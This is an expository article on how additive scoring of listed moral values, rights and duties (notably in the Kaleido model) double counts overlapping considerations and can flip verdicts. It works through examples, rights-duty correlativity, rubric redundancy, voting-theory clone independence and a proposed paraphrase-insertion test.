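# Double Counting of Overlapping Moral Considerations When Scores Are Added into a Verdict

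## From a list of moral considerations to a verdict

Double counting means giving one moral concern too much weight because several items on a list express it. It can happen in systems that judge an act by listing the relevant values, rights and duties, scoring each one and adding up the scores. Some of these systems now run on language models, but the problem is older. Decision analysts, who help people choose between options by scoring them on several criteria, have long warned against scoring the same thing twice, and moral philosophers have studied when two reasons for an act are really the same reason.

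Suppose a son wonders whether to hide his father's car keys because his father drives badly at night and won't stop. A language model might list the father's safety and the safety of other road users in favour of hiding the keys. Against it, the model might list the value of autonomy, a right to self-determination and a duty to respect a person's choices. Each of these three is sensible to raise, but they may all be the same objection, that the father should decide this for himself. If so, adding their scores counts that objection three times, and this alone can reverse the verdict.

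Each item on such a list has two scores. Relevance, from 0 to 1, is how much the consideration bears on the act. Valence ranges from −1 (opposes the act) to +1 (supports it). Additive aggregation multiplies relevance by valence for each item and sums the products. A positive total favours the act and a negative total counts against it.

### How Kaleido builds and scores the list

The explicit formula comes from *Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which presents Kaleido, a model that takes a situation described in ordinary words, generates considerations for it and scores them. The researchers were motivated by value pluralism, the view that there are many values and they don't all reduce to one. Because AI systems learn averages by default, the researchers wanted a model that would keep the conflicts between values visible.

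The training data, ValuePrism, started from 1.3 million situations that users had typed into the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that gives moral judgments. Filtering left 31,000. For each one, the team asked GPT-4 to list relevant values, rights and duties, explain each in a sentence, and label it as supporting the act, opposing it, or possibly either. This produced 218,000 items, about seven per situation, for a little over $1,000. The researchers thought their own lists were more precise than GPT-4's, but GPT-4's were often broader.

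They gave GPT-4 and the later model three kinds of item to look for:

- Values are intrinsic goods or ideals that people pursue or cherish, such as happiness or justice.
- Rights are entitlements or claims that individuals have against others or against society.
- Duties are obligations that people owe to others or to society, and they hold whether or not the person wants to comply.

Crowdworkers then checked a tenth of the data. All three annotators rated an item as good 91% of the time, and they suggested a missing item 0.35% of the time. In a separate survey of about 600 people in the United States, respondents agreed with 81% of the items they saw, and 30% of the time they reported a missing perspective, though many of those replies did not say what it was. These checks test for bad and missing items, so an item can pass both and still repeat another item.

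The main version of Kaleido has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It goes from a situation to a scored list in four steps:

1. It generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties, keeping the most probable outputs.
2. It scores each candidate for relevance. The score is the probability the model puts on the word "relevant" as against "irrelevant".
3. A filter drops candidates with low relevance, along with any that are too similar to an item already on the list. About eight survive on average.
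4. The model gives each survivor three probabilities for valence: supports, opposes, or either.

When someone lies to protect a friend's feelings, honesty is relevant and opposes the act, the friend's well-being is relevant and supports it, and economic well-being is not relevant. The scores also change with context. Health has little relevance to "Leticia kisses Marco", but if Marco is sick, it becomes relevant and opposes the kiss.

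The team trained the relevance score using items GPT-4 had written for a situation as positive examples and items it had written for other situations as negative examples. The score is therefore close to an estimate of whether GPT-4 would have listed an item for a given situation, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't measure how important the item is. The duty to keep a promise, for instance, is relevant both to skipping a lunch and to abandoning a business partner, but it weighs more in the second case.

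### The decision rule and its record

To turn the list into a verdict, Sorensen and colleagues add it up:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

Here *a* is the act, the sum runs over every value, right or duty *v* on the list, R(v|a) is the relevance of that item to the act, and V(v|a) is its valence. Kaleido's valence consists of three probabilities, for "supports", "opposes" and "either". Subtracting the probability of "opposes" from that of "supports" can reduce these to a single number, which is near zero for an "either" item.

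The researchers claimed that the rule has two advantages. Anyone can inspect how much each item contributed to the outcome, and a user who does not want a value to count can set its weight to zero. Both claims are true of individual items, but a user who sets "autonomy" to zero in the car-keys case still has self-determination and respect for choice in the total, and would have to notice and remove them too.

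It would be unfair to treat the rule as the point of the project. The paper presents it as an easy extension of a system whose focus was modelling diverse values, not making judgments. Still, the team did test it, on the moral-acceptability part of CommonsenseNormBank, a collection of everyday moral judgments. Kaleido had no training on the task. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts:

| Portion | Kaleido's sum | After recalibration | Always giving the commonest answer | Delphi |
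| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SBIC (online speech, some of it hateful) | 64.4 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 82.9 |
| ETHICS | 77.9 | 78.0 | 51.6 | 86.2 |
| Moral Stories | 75.4 | 76.2 | 50.0 | 86.5 |
| Social Chemistry | 48.2 | 63.0 | 46.7 | 78.0 |

The sum scored about 25 points higher than always guessing the most common answer on ETHICS and Moral Stories, but barely beat that baseline on the other two portions. Recalibrating Kaleido's outputs with a light logistic regression added almost 15 points on Social Chemistry, which suggests that much of the error there came from where the system set the thresholds between good, neutral and bad. This kind of correction adjusts the finished prediction, so it cannot identify a concern that was counted twice in the total. Delphi, which had supervised training, still scored higher on all four portions.

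These results are respectable for a model that was not trained on the task, but they provide little evidence about the addition step. The evaluation compares the model with Delphi and trivial baselines, which doesn't show whether a wrong verdict came from the list, the scores or the sum.

There is better evidence about the scores, and relevance looks like the weak part. Crowdworkers judged 92% of the 3-billion-parameter model's valence labels correct. For relevance, the team collected 18 human ratings on each of 700 items and compared the model's score with the share of people who called the item relevant. The correlation was between 0.25 and 0.31 across five model sizes, and it was lowest for the largest model, perhaps because that model's scores were overconfident. Part of the weakness may be an artefact, because the raters seem to have called nearly everything relevant, which leaves little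 variation to predict. Even so, relevance is the only weight in the formula, and a correlation of 0.3 is weak support for using it as one.

### What later systems do with the parts

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly reused Kaleido's components without its verdict formula. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) use Kaleido as a comparison method for choosing between possible replies to a question. They convert its three valence probabilities into one score for each attribute (1 for agreeing with it, 0.5 for either, 0 for opposing it) and pick the reply whose scores are closest to the user's desired profile. The distance is Euclidean, so it sums squared gaps across attributes, and two attributes that measured the same thing would count twice in the choice, even though the method gives no verdict of "right" or "wrong".

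*VISPA* (2026) also uses a relevance score, but computes it with a model that tests whether one text implies another. It then uses the six most relevant values to guide distinct perspectives. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) uses the Value Kaleidoscope data as one of four test sets for 12 open models. The models reason in prose and then output a label such as "support" or "oppose", with no explicit arithmetic. A model working this way may still give a repeated concern too much weight, but there are no scores to check for it.

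*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) does aggregate over a set of priorities when comparing two responses. It totals the evidence for each response separately, then uses the two totals to calculate how strong the evidence is overall and how clearly one response leads. It calls the overall strength "valence", a word Kaleido does not use in this sense. Keeping both measures distinguishes indifference, where the evidence is weak on both sides, from conflict, where it is strong and similar on both sides. A single net score would be near zero in either case.

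Safety moderation still uses explicit sums. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), which shares six authors with *Value Kaleidoscope*, uses a language model to list everyone whom a reply to a user's request might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit them, and the effects of each action. For each effect, the system multiplies weights for the type of action and the effect's likelihood, extent and immediacy. It then adds the products for all the effects to get a harmfulness score. The models that produced the training data listed on average more than 10 stakeholders per request, 3 to 10 actions per stakeholder and 3 to 7 effects per action, so even the low end comes to about 90 terms. The team fitted the 28 weights to 500 requests with known labels, half harmful and half benign, rather than using relevance scores. The finished system averaged an F1 score (a measure that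 combines precision and recall) of 0.81 on public benchmarks, against less than 0.72 for existing moderation systems. It performed much better than Kaleido, but on a narrower task.

Researchers also use sums to describe judgments that someone else has made. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical dilemmas with two options each and tagged every option +1, 0 or −1 on autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. (Their instrument is also called ValuePrism, but it is unrelated to Kaleido's data.) They then fitted weights for the four principles to best explain which options a doctor or a model chose. When other physicians tagged the cases again, pairs of them agreed only 59% of the time, and most disagreements were over whether a principle applied at all.

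*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models roughly add moral ratings even when nobody tells them to. Ten frontier models compared people described by a single act, which gave every act a rating, and then compared people described by two acts. The sum of the two acts' ratings explained 73% of the variation in how the models rated the pairs. Some of the remaining variation was systematic. In every model, a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong outranked a person with two minor virtues, even though the sums were nearly equal. The study is about a person's record rather than considerations bearing on one act, and each pair drew its acts from two different moral domains, so it doesn't show what the models do with two items that overlap.

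### MoReBench: a current sum over moral items

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning in language models, adds up scores over many moral items. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 criteria, about 23 for each of its 1,000 dilemmas. A criterion might require a model's response to identify a particular stakeholder or explain a particular trade-off. The experts give each criterion a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), with no zero. Another language model decides whether the response meets each criterion.

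The result is a grade for the reasoning, not a verdict on the act. In a check on 30 cases, experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The score for one dilemma simplifies to

s = Σ r × |p| / Σ |p|

where *p* is a criterion's weight. For the formula to do what the surrounding text describes, *r* has to be +1 when the response does the right thing by the criterion (meeting a positive one, avoiding a negative one) and −1 when it does not. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with weights +3, +2 and −1, and a response meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third. It scores (3 − 2 + 1) / 6, or 0.33. Now suppose the expert had written the +3 criterion twice in different words. The same response scores (3 + 3 − 2 + 1) / 9, or 0.56. Dividing by the total weight keeps the scale fixed,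 but it doesn't stop the repeated concern from taking a larger share of it.

The experts' instructions require criteria that cover all the important considerations in a dilemma, with "no overlap among different criteria". A second expert reviews each rubric and can edit it before the research team looks at it. Kaleido's list comes straight from a model's 100 most probable outputs, so the similarity filter is the only check on overlap.

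## How one moral concern enters the list several times

Sorensen and colleagues print ten randomly chosen Kaleido outputs, and one of them is the list for "Stealing candy from a baby". All seven items oppose the act:

| Slot | Item | Kaleido's explanation, shortened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | Well-being of the baby | The theft may distress the baby |
| Value | Respect for others' property | Stealing the candy violates this value |
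| Value | Happiness | The thief may be happy for a moment, the baby unhappy |
| Value | Justice | The theft disregards the baby's rights to its belongings |
| Right | The baby's right to have their property respected | Nobody should take the baby's things without permission |
| Duty | Duty not to harm (baby's well-being) | The theft can make the baby sad |
| Duty | Duty to respect others' property | One must not take other people's things without permission |

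The candy belongs to the baby, and taking it will upset the baby. Those two concerns cover more or less the whole list. Respect for property appears as a value, a right and a duty, and the explanation for "Justice" is also about the baby's belongings. The other three items are about distress. One could understand justice more widely, for instance as a ban on exploiting the defenceless, but Kaleido's explanation doesn't include that wider sense.

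The repeats do little harm here because nothing on the list favours the theft. But Kaleido builds its lists the same way for hard cases.

### Paraphrase among a hundred candidates

Kaleido takes a situation as input and generates a single value, right or duty. The hundred candidates come from a beam search, which extends the most probable partial texts word by word. Kaleido generates each candidate without using the others as input, so one wording of "honesty" doesn't make a second one less likely. Beam search may even make paraphrases more common, since texts that share most of their words tend to have similar probabilities.

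The training data, ValuePrism, contain many wordings of the same concern, so a model trained on them has many ways to phrase the father's objection to losing his car keys. Only 4,200 of the 97,700 values are distinct, so the average value appears about 23 times in the same words. The 71,600 duties include 12,800 distinct ones, so the average duty appears fewer than six times. Some of the variety among duties is real, because they often name a particular person or task, but some is only wording. A single table in the paper contains "Duty of honesty", "Duty to tell the truth", "Duty to be truthful" and "Duty to be honest". When the team clustered similar items, one cluster had 87 entries about respect for autonomy and another had 158 about ensuring safety. Those numbers are far too small to include every occurrence among 218,000 items, so they are probably counts of different wordings.

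Although these wordings come from many situations, two of them can appear on the same list, as in the output for "Driving at the maximum speed of the road". That list includes the values "Rule-following" and "Law-abiding behavior", which both oppose the act, and the explanation for rule-following is about obeying traffic laws. The list also includes a "Duty to follow traffic laws".

### Asking for values, then rights, then duties

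That last item has a different origin. The team's prompt to GPT-4 set out a template with separate headings for values, rights and duties. GPT-4 could write "N/A" under a heading and sometimes did, for example under rights for "Calling your dad on his birthday". But the prompt had no instruction to leave out a duty that restates a right or value already on the list.

Kaleido learned from the results. For "Giving your friend money for his birthday" it lists the value "Reciprocity" and the "Duty to Reciprocity", both in support. The explanation for the value already mentions "a sense of duty to reciprocate". In the output for high-fiving someone because their dog passed away, "Compassion" is on the list twice in identical form, once as a value and once as a duty. (Kaleido's similarity filter compares items only within a type, so it lets this pair through.)

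GPT-4's own lists have the same problem, even though it wrote each list in one pass. For "robbing for eating", a right to property and a duty to respect others' property both count against the act, while "Survival" and a "Duty to survive" both count for it. Repeats can therefore build up on either side, and there is no reason to expect them to balance.

A concern can also be repeated when a list is written from several viewpoints. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write criteria for grading an answer from the viewpoint of five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator. They found that the model can independently produce the same requirement for different roles, and that it sometimes writes identical criteria within one role.

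### Rights and duties as two descriptions of one relation

The pairing of rights with duties has a deeper source than a missing line in a prompt. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld gave the standard account in 1913, in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*. He thought that lawyers used "right" for several different relations, and he set apart the strictest of them, which philosophers now call a claim-right:

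A has a claim against B that B do *x* if and only if B owes A a duty to do *x*.

Hohfeld held that claims and duties are correlative. In his example, if X has a right that Y stay off X's land, then Y has a duty to X to stay off it. The right and the duty are one relation, described first from X's side and then from Y's, just as "the father is taller than the son" and "the son is shorter than the father" state one fact.

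In the candy case, the baby has a claim that a passer-by leave the candy alone, which is the same thing as the passer-by's duty to the baby to leave it alone. Kaleido's "duty to respect others' property" is more general, since it covers every owner, but the baby is the only owner in the story.

The prompt's definitions cover both a person's right and the duty others have to respect it, so a model that follows them carefully will list each claim twice. Because this repetition correctly follows the instructions, a more capable model would not necessarily avoid it.

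Some philosophers reject the strict equivalence. Joseph Raz, for example, held that a right is the ground of other people's duties and can give rise to new duties as circumstances change. On that view the right and the duty are distinct, but the duty still exists because of the right. (Whether a right adds weight beyond the interest it protects is a further question.)

Correlativity also covers only part of what people call rights. Hohfeld distinguished claims from several other relations, two of which matter here:

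- A liberty is the absence of a duty. Someone is at liberty to do something if they have no duty not to do it. The "Right to freedom of movement" on the driving list is at least partly a liberty, and no duty on the list restates it.
- A power is the ability to change claims and duties. An owner who gives something away ends other people's duty to leave it alone. The right to marry is partly a power, because marrying creates new claims and duties between the spouses.

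Many everyday rights are bundles of liberties and claims. Free speech, for example, includes a liberty to speak and a claim that others not prevent it, and only the claim has a matching duty.

Some duties have no matching right. On many views, charity is one of them. A person ought to give to the poor, but no particular poor person can demand the money. The prompt asked GPT-4 to mark each duty as "perfect" (owed to someone in particular) or "imperfect" (owed to no one in particular), with charity as the example of an imperfect duty. Sorensen and colleagues ignored these marks when they built the final dataset. The marks could have helped identify overlaps, because a perfect duty is likely to have a matching right on the list, but they would have been only a rough guide. GPT-4 called the duty to obey the law perfect in a case about speeding and the duty to uphold the law imperfect in the case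 about robbery.

### What the averages can show

For each situation, ValuePrism lists an average of 3.15 values, 1.58 rights and 2.31 duties, or about seven items in total. These averages limit how often a right and a duty can repeat the same concern. If each right matches at most one duty, there are at most 1.58 matching pairs per situation on average, so removing one item from each pair would shorten the list by at most 22%. An average of at least 0.73 duties per situation would have no matching right.

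The averages don't show how many such pairs there are. They would be the same whether every list had seven separate concerns or two concerns worded seven ways. The 22% isn't an upper limit on repetition in general either, because values can repeat rights, duties and other values. Sorensen and colleagues counted which items occur together, but only within each type, so their counts can't show how often a right to property appears with a duty to respect property.

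### A general item beside its specific form

The driving list also has a "Right to safety" and a "Right to life and physical integrity". Kaleido's explanation for both is the danger to people on the road. Road safety protects life and physical integrity, so the second right is a more specific form of the first. Similarly, the list for someone who honks ten times after another driver cuts them off has "Respect for others", "Courtesy" and a "Duty to be a considerate driver", all opposing the honking. Courtesy is one way of respecting people, and considerate driving is courtesy applied to driving.

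*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a language model to compare each new grading criterion with those already on the list. Its prompt defines a criterion as overlapping if it has the same intent as an earlier one, is strictly narrower or broader, or has at least 70% of its meaning covered by the earlier one. Under this rule, "Be concise" and "avoid unnecessary verbosity" overlap.

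The rule treats narrower and broader items alike, but deleting the broader item can remove a concern that the narrower one doesn't cover. For "Going 50 mph over the speed limit to get my wife to a hospital", GPT-4 listed the value "Safety", which it explained as the risk to the driver, the passengers and others on the road. It also listed a "Right to safety", which it explained as the right of other drivers and pedestrians not to be endangered. The value already covers everyone the right covers, so the right counts the same risk again. But deleting the value would leave out the risk to the driver and the wife.

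### Items that look alike but differ

Two items that mention "safety" may be different concerns. The driver's safety, for example, is separate from the safety of other road users. On an empty test track only the driver is at risk, while in a heavily armoured truck on a busy street nearly all the risk falls on others. The driver can also accept a risk to himself but can't accept one on a pedestrian's behalf. In the car-keys case, the father's own safety and the safety of other people on the road are therefore two considerations in favour of hiding the keys, and listing both is not double counting.

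*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives two tests for grading criteria that also work fairly well for moral considerations. The first is whether separate criteria provide different information or reward the same property again. The second is whether removing a criterion would change anything besides the distribution of points. If it wouldn't, the criterion is redundant. The guide warns against calling criteria redundant merely because they depend on each other. A program has to compile before it can pass its tests, but it can compile and still fail them, so these are two checks. Likewise, a person usually needs to be alive to make choices, but concern for life is not the same as concern for autonomy.

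### How often models repeat themselves

The closest recent measurements are of rubrics that models write to grade other models' work. In *ARCO* (2026), Tian, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write criteria for each step a search agent takes as it looks up information to answer a question, and to average the scores on them. They varied the number of criteria from one to nine, then grouped the criteria for each step by meaning. Nine criteria covered only about three themes. The ratio of themes to criteria was roughly twice as high with three criteria, which implies that those covered about two themes. Nearly all the repetition was paraphrase rather than exact copying.

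This was a different task from moral judgment, and the quota of nine meant the model had to keep writing even when it had run out of points. Kaleido has a larger quota of a hundred candidates, but it filters them afterwards. *Rubricon* (2026), another system for generating rubrics, describes near-duplicates as only an occasional problem.

Two groups of researchers see a possible use for the repetition. Tian and colleagues suggest that the model paraphrases a theme to emphasise it, and Fu and colleagues note that agreement between roles can signal that a criterion is important. The first suggestion is doubtful, because the reward signal in *ARCO* trains the scores but not the text of the criteria. The second has some force, but the five roles are one model with five prompts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. In Kaleido's lists, a concern can also collect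 more entries simply because the language has more forms for it. Property, for example, fits easily as a value, a right and a duty, while kindness has no obvious corresponding right.

The amount of repetition also depends on how one measures it. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, define redundancy as the share of pairs whose similarity is above a threshold τ:

Redundancy@τ = (number of pairs with similarity above τ) / (n(n − 1)/2)

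The candy list has seven items, which make 21 pairs. If only the three plain property items count as similar to each other, three of the 21 pairs are similar and redundancy is 14%. Yet those three items are 43% of the list. Redundancy can therefore be low even when one concern makes up a large part of the total.

How similarity is defined also matters. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared expert criteria for health answers with criteria written by three current models, including Opus-5. A language model judged which criteria matched, and the overall agreement score was around 0.5 with one prompt and as low as 0.1 with a stricter one.

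Skalnes and colleagues instead propose editing an answer so that it passes or fails one set of criteria, then checking whether its score on the other set changes. Edits that made answers worse usually lowered both scores, but edits that improved an answer on one set did little for its score on the other. Two criteria can therefore fail together without measuring the same thing, so a single edit that changes both scores is weak evidence of overlap.

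One can do something similar with a moral list by changing the facts of the case. If the candy turns out to belong to the supposed thief, the value, the right and the duty concerning property all drop off the list, while the baby's distress remains. If the baby sleeps through the theft and never misses the candy, the distress drops off and all three property items remain.

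## What repeats do to the total

The list for stealing a baby's candy had nothing in favour of the theft, so its repeats couldn't change the verdict. The car-keys case has considerations on both sides. Suppose a model scores them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Consideration | Relevance | Valence | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of other road users | 0.95 | +0.80 | +0.76 |
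| The father's health | 0.60 | +0.70 | +0.42 |
| Autonomy | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| Right to self-determination | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.72 |
| Duty to respect a person's choices | 0.90 | −0.80 | −0.72 |

The two considerations in favour of hiding the keys add up to 1.18. If the last three items are one objection, it should count once, and the total is 1.18 − 0.72 = +0.46, which favours hiding the keys. Counting the objection twice gives −0.26, which reverses the verdict. Counting it three times gives −0.98, which is about twice as far from zero as the correct total.

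### When the verdict turns

Let P be the total support for an act, and let one opposing concern have weight c. If the list has k items expressing that concern, the total is

V = P − kc

and the verdict turns against the act when k is greater than P/c. In the car-keys case P/c is 1.18/0.72, or about 1.64, so two listings are enough.

Each repeat lowers the total by c, the concern's weight, so a single repeat reverses the verdict whenever c is larger than the correct margin (here 0.72 against 0.46). Close cases are therefore most at risk, and they are probably where people most want help. No item can contribute more than 1 in either direction, so a margin above 1 is safe against any one repeat, and a margin above 2 is safe against any two.

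Repeats on both sides partly cancel. If the supporting items sum to P and each appears m times, while an opposing item of size c appears k times, the total is mP − kc. The verdict becomes negative when k/m is greater than P/c.

When all the items are on one side, repeats can exaggerate the total but cannot reverse the verdict. Sorensen and colleagues wrote 20 situations in which they thought every consideration fell on the same side. Kaleido listed no supporting items for the ten bad acts, such as genocide, and no opposing items for the ten good ones, such as making a friend smile.

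They can exaggerate a total a lot. The sample run that Sorensen and colleagues published with Kaleido's code is for "Biking to work instead of driving", and it has eight items:

| Item | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
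| Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duty to promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

With valence defined as "supports" minus "opposes", the sum is +4.62. If the three environmental items are one concern and the two health items are another, keeping only the highest-scoring item for each lowers the sum to +1.66. The total still favors biking, but by little more than a third of the apparent margin.

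Every score in the relevance column is between 0.98 and 1.00, so relevance barely separates major considerations from minor ones. The sum is therefore close to a count of the items, adjusted for which way each one points, and a repeated item counts in full.

### Rescaling the sum

An obvious idea is to divide by the number of items, so that a longer list doesn't automatically produce a larger total. In the car-keys case this gives:

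| Items expressing the father's objection | Sum | Sum divided by number of items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.46 | +0.153 |
| 2 | −0.26 | −0.065 |
| 3 | −0.98 | −0.196 |

The sign is still wrong, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. For the same reason, dividing by the total weight, as *MOREBENCH* does, doesn't correct it.

Averaging removes the effect of repetition only when the list repeats every concern equally often. If the model wrote all three considerations three times, including the two in favour, the sum would be 3 × 0.46 = +1.38. This is a less serious problem, because the verdict would still be right, though it would look three times as strong as it should. Dividing by the nine items gives +0.153, the same average as without the repeats.

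### Why better scores or a corrected total would not help

Kaleido scores each item separately. Its relevance function takes a situation and one item, such as "Do a pushup" and the value "Health", and returns a probability without using the rest of the list. The valence function works the same way. "Autonomy" therefore gets the same score whether it is the only statement of the father's objection or one of three.

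A scorer that looks at one item at a time can't avoid this error, however accurate it is. When a list has only one of the three items for the father's objection, that item should contribute −0.72. To get those lists right, the scorer must give each item −0.72 on every list for this situation. On the list that has all three, they then add up to −2.16, when together they should contribute −0.72. If the scorer gave each item a third of the weight, it would get that list right but be wrong about lists with only one or two of the items.

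Correcting the finished total fails for a related reason. Imagine a second son whose father also drives badly, with the same 1.18 in favour of hiding the keys. This father accepts that his son may decide, but the son promised never to touch the keys, and the father needs the car to take a neighbour to dialysis. Suppose these two separate objections contribute −0.72 each, giving a correct total of −0.26. The first son's total is also −0.26, but it is wrong because his list includes both autonomy and self-determination, which are the same objection. Any rule that uses only the total has to treat the two cases alike. So does a rule that uses the supporting and opposing totals separately, because both lists have 1.18 in favour and 1.44 against.

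The logistic regression that improved Kaleido's results on CommonsenseNormBank can correct only a general lean toward one verdict. If objections tended to be repeated more often than supporting considerations, for instance, moving the threshold between "good" and "bad" would fix some verdicts but spoil some close cases that had no repeats.

### Repeats and the measure of controversy

Sorensen and colleagues also use Kaleido's output to flag situations on which people are likely to disagree. They measure entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one outcome and highest when the outcomes are equally likely. They hypothesized that high entropy means the verdict depends on which value a person puts first.

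Sorensen and colleagues tested whether Kaleido's entropy predicts ambiguity or controversy, using two datasets. MoralChoice has 687 moral scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. In Social Chemistry, crowdworkers estimated how many people would agree with a judgment of an action. The team treated actions with at least 99% agreement as uncontroversial and those with 50% or less as controversial. On both datasets, situations with higher entropy were more likely to be ambiguous or controversial, although Kaleido was not trained on either question. The result is real, but the test was fairly easy, because the Social Chemistry comparison leaves out actions with between 50% and 99% agreement and the team chose the entropy threshold that gave the best F1 score.

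The paper doesn't give a formula for the entropy. A plausible reconstruction is to multiply each item's three valence probabilities by its relevance, add them up over the list, and rescale the three totals so that they sum to 1. The entropy in bits is then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where *p* runs over the shares for "supports", "opposes" and "either". This fits the team's remark that they set "either" to zero for two datasets without a neutral answer, which suggests that the system keeps the three totals separate.

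On this reading, and leaving out "either", the car-keys case gives:

| Items expressing the father's objection | Share in favour | Share against | Entropy | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 0.96 | Hide the keys |
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 0.99 | Don't |
| 3 | 35% | 65% | 0.94 | Don't |
| 6 | 21% | 79% | 0.75 | Don't |

Entropy peaks at 1 bit when the two sides are equal, which is also where the verdict flips. Repeating a consideration on the weaker side therefore raises entropy at first, making the case look more controversial, and then lowers it once that side outweighs the other. Entropy is nearly the same whether the consideration is listed once or three times, so a user who relied on it as a warning would get about the same warning for the right verdict as for the wrong one.

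If the repeats are on the side that was already stronger, they only lower the entropy. Out of a maximum of 1.58 bits, the full biking list has an entropy of 1.19, compared with 1.45 for the version with one environmental item and one health item. The repeats make biking look more settled than it is. The exact figures depend on the reconstruction, but any measure that peaks when the two sides balance would move in the same directions.

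### Partial overlap

The repeats so far have been complete, but many items overlap only in part. Suppose the model adds the father's dignity to the list, because hiding his keys treats him like a child. Part of this concern repeats the autonomy objection, and part is new, since being treated like a child is humiliating even for someone who would have agreed to stop driving.

For two considerations A and B on the same side, with separate weights w(A) and w(B), the joint weight is

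w(A and B) = w(A) + w(B) − o(A, B)

where *o* is the weight of the concern they share. This is the inclusion-exclusion formula, familiar from counting the members of two clubs, where anyone who belongs to both must be subtracted once. The overlap *o* is zero for separate considerations. It can't be larger than the smaller of the two weights, and if B merely repeats A, it equals the whole of w(B). (Three or more overlapping items need further terms.)

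Suppose dignity has a weight of 0.50 against hiding the keys, and 0.30 of that weight comes from the autonomy objection. Autonomy and dignity then weigh 0.72 + 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.92 together, and the correct total is 1.18 − 0.92 = +0.26. Plain addition gives 1.18 − 1.22 = −0.04, which reverses the verdict even though neither item fully repeats the other. As with full repeats, the verdict reverses because the weight counted twice (0.30) is larger than the correct margin (0.26).

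The overlap *o* is hard to find because it can't be calculated from the scores alone. Two items with weights of 0.72 and 0.50 could share anything from 0 to 0.50, so someone has to judge them together.

### Verdicts should not depend on restatement

These examples suggest that, under any method of turning a list into a verdict, adding an item that only restates one already on the list should not change the verdict. If people also read the size of the total as the strength of the case, the total shouldn't change either. Adding scores changes the total whenever the restated item has a non-zero score, and in close cases it can change the verdict too.

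The requirement is necessary but not sufficient. A method that used only the strongest consideration on each side would meet it, since a copy can't be stronger than the strongest one. But in the car-keys case, that method would compare 0.76 with 0.72 and ignore the father's health.

Voting theory has a similar requirement called independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, gives the standard definition. Candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. Removing all but one of the clones should not change who wins, unless the winner was removed, in which case the remaining clone should win.

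*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) illustrates the way common voting rules fail. Suppose 62 voters prefer candidate A and 38 prefer B. Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first places wins, A wins. If a clone of A then enters the race and A's supporters split 28 to 34 between the two, B wins with 38, so adding the clone has made its own side lose.

Under the Borda count, clones can help their own side, as repeats do in a sum. A candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate ranked below it. With only A and B in the race, A wins by 62 points to 38. If a clone of B is added and everyone ranks it just behind B, A gets two points from each of its 62 supporters, for a total of 124. B gets one point from each of those voters and two from each of its own 38 supporters, for a total of 138, and wins. *Obvious Independence of Clones* proves that enough clones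 of B will reverse any lead A has, provided at least one voter prefers B.

Some rules do pass. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) reports that, of the well-known rules Tideman checked, only the single transferable vote met his criterion. With a single winner, this is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. In the plurality example, it would eliminate A first, with 28 votes, and transfer those votes to the clone, which would beat B by 62 to 38.

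The comparison with moral lists is limited, because clones are extra options, while repeats are extra reasons bearing on a single act. Repeats are therefore more like extra voters, whom an election should count. A voting rule can also detect clones and allow for them using the ballots alone, because every voter ranks them together, but repeats can't be detected from moral scores alone. The two sons' lists had the same scores and could be told apart only by what the items meant, so a method that handles repeats properly needs information about those meanings.

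Partial overlap also has a counterpart in voting. Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones, for example by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. With four or more candidates, three rules that are independent of perfect clones (instant runoff, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule) lose that independence when the clones are even slightly imperfect. But in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberation groups and figure-skating judges, the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the result. By analogy, a method that handles exact repeats correctly may still go wrong on near-repeats, so it needs testing on both.

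### A test by inserting a paraphrase

Anyone with access to a system of this kind can test whether it meets the requirement:

1. Run the system on a situation and record the list, the scores and the verdict.
2. Pick one item and write a paraphrase of it. Have people who haven't seen the scores confirm that it adds nothing new.
3. Score the paraphrase in the same way as the other items, add it to the list and recompute the verdict.
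4. Repeat this for every item and for many situations, and record how often the verdict flips and how far the total moves.

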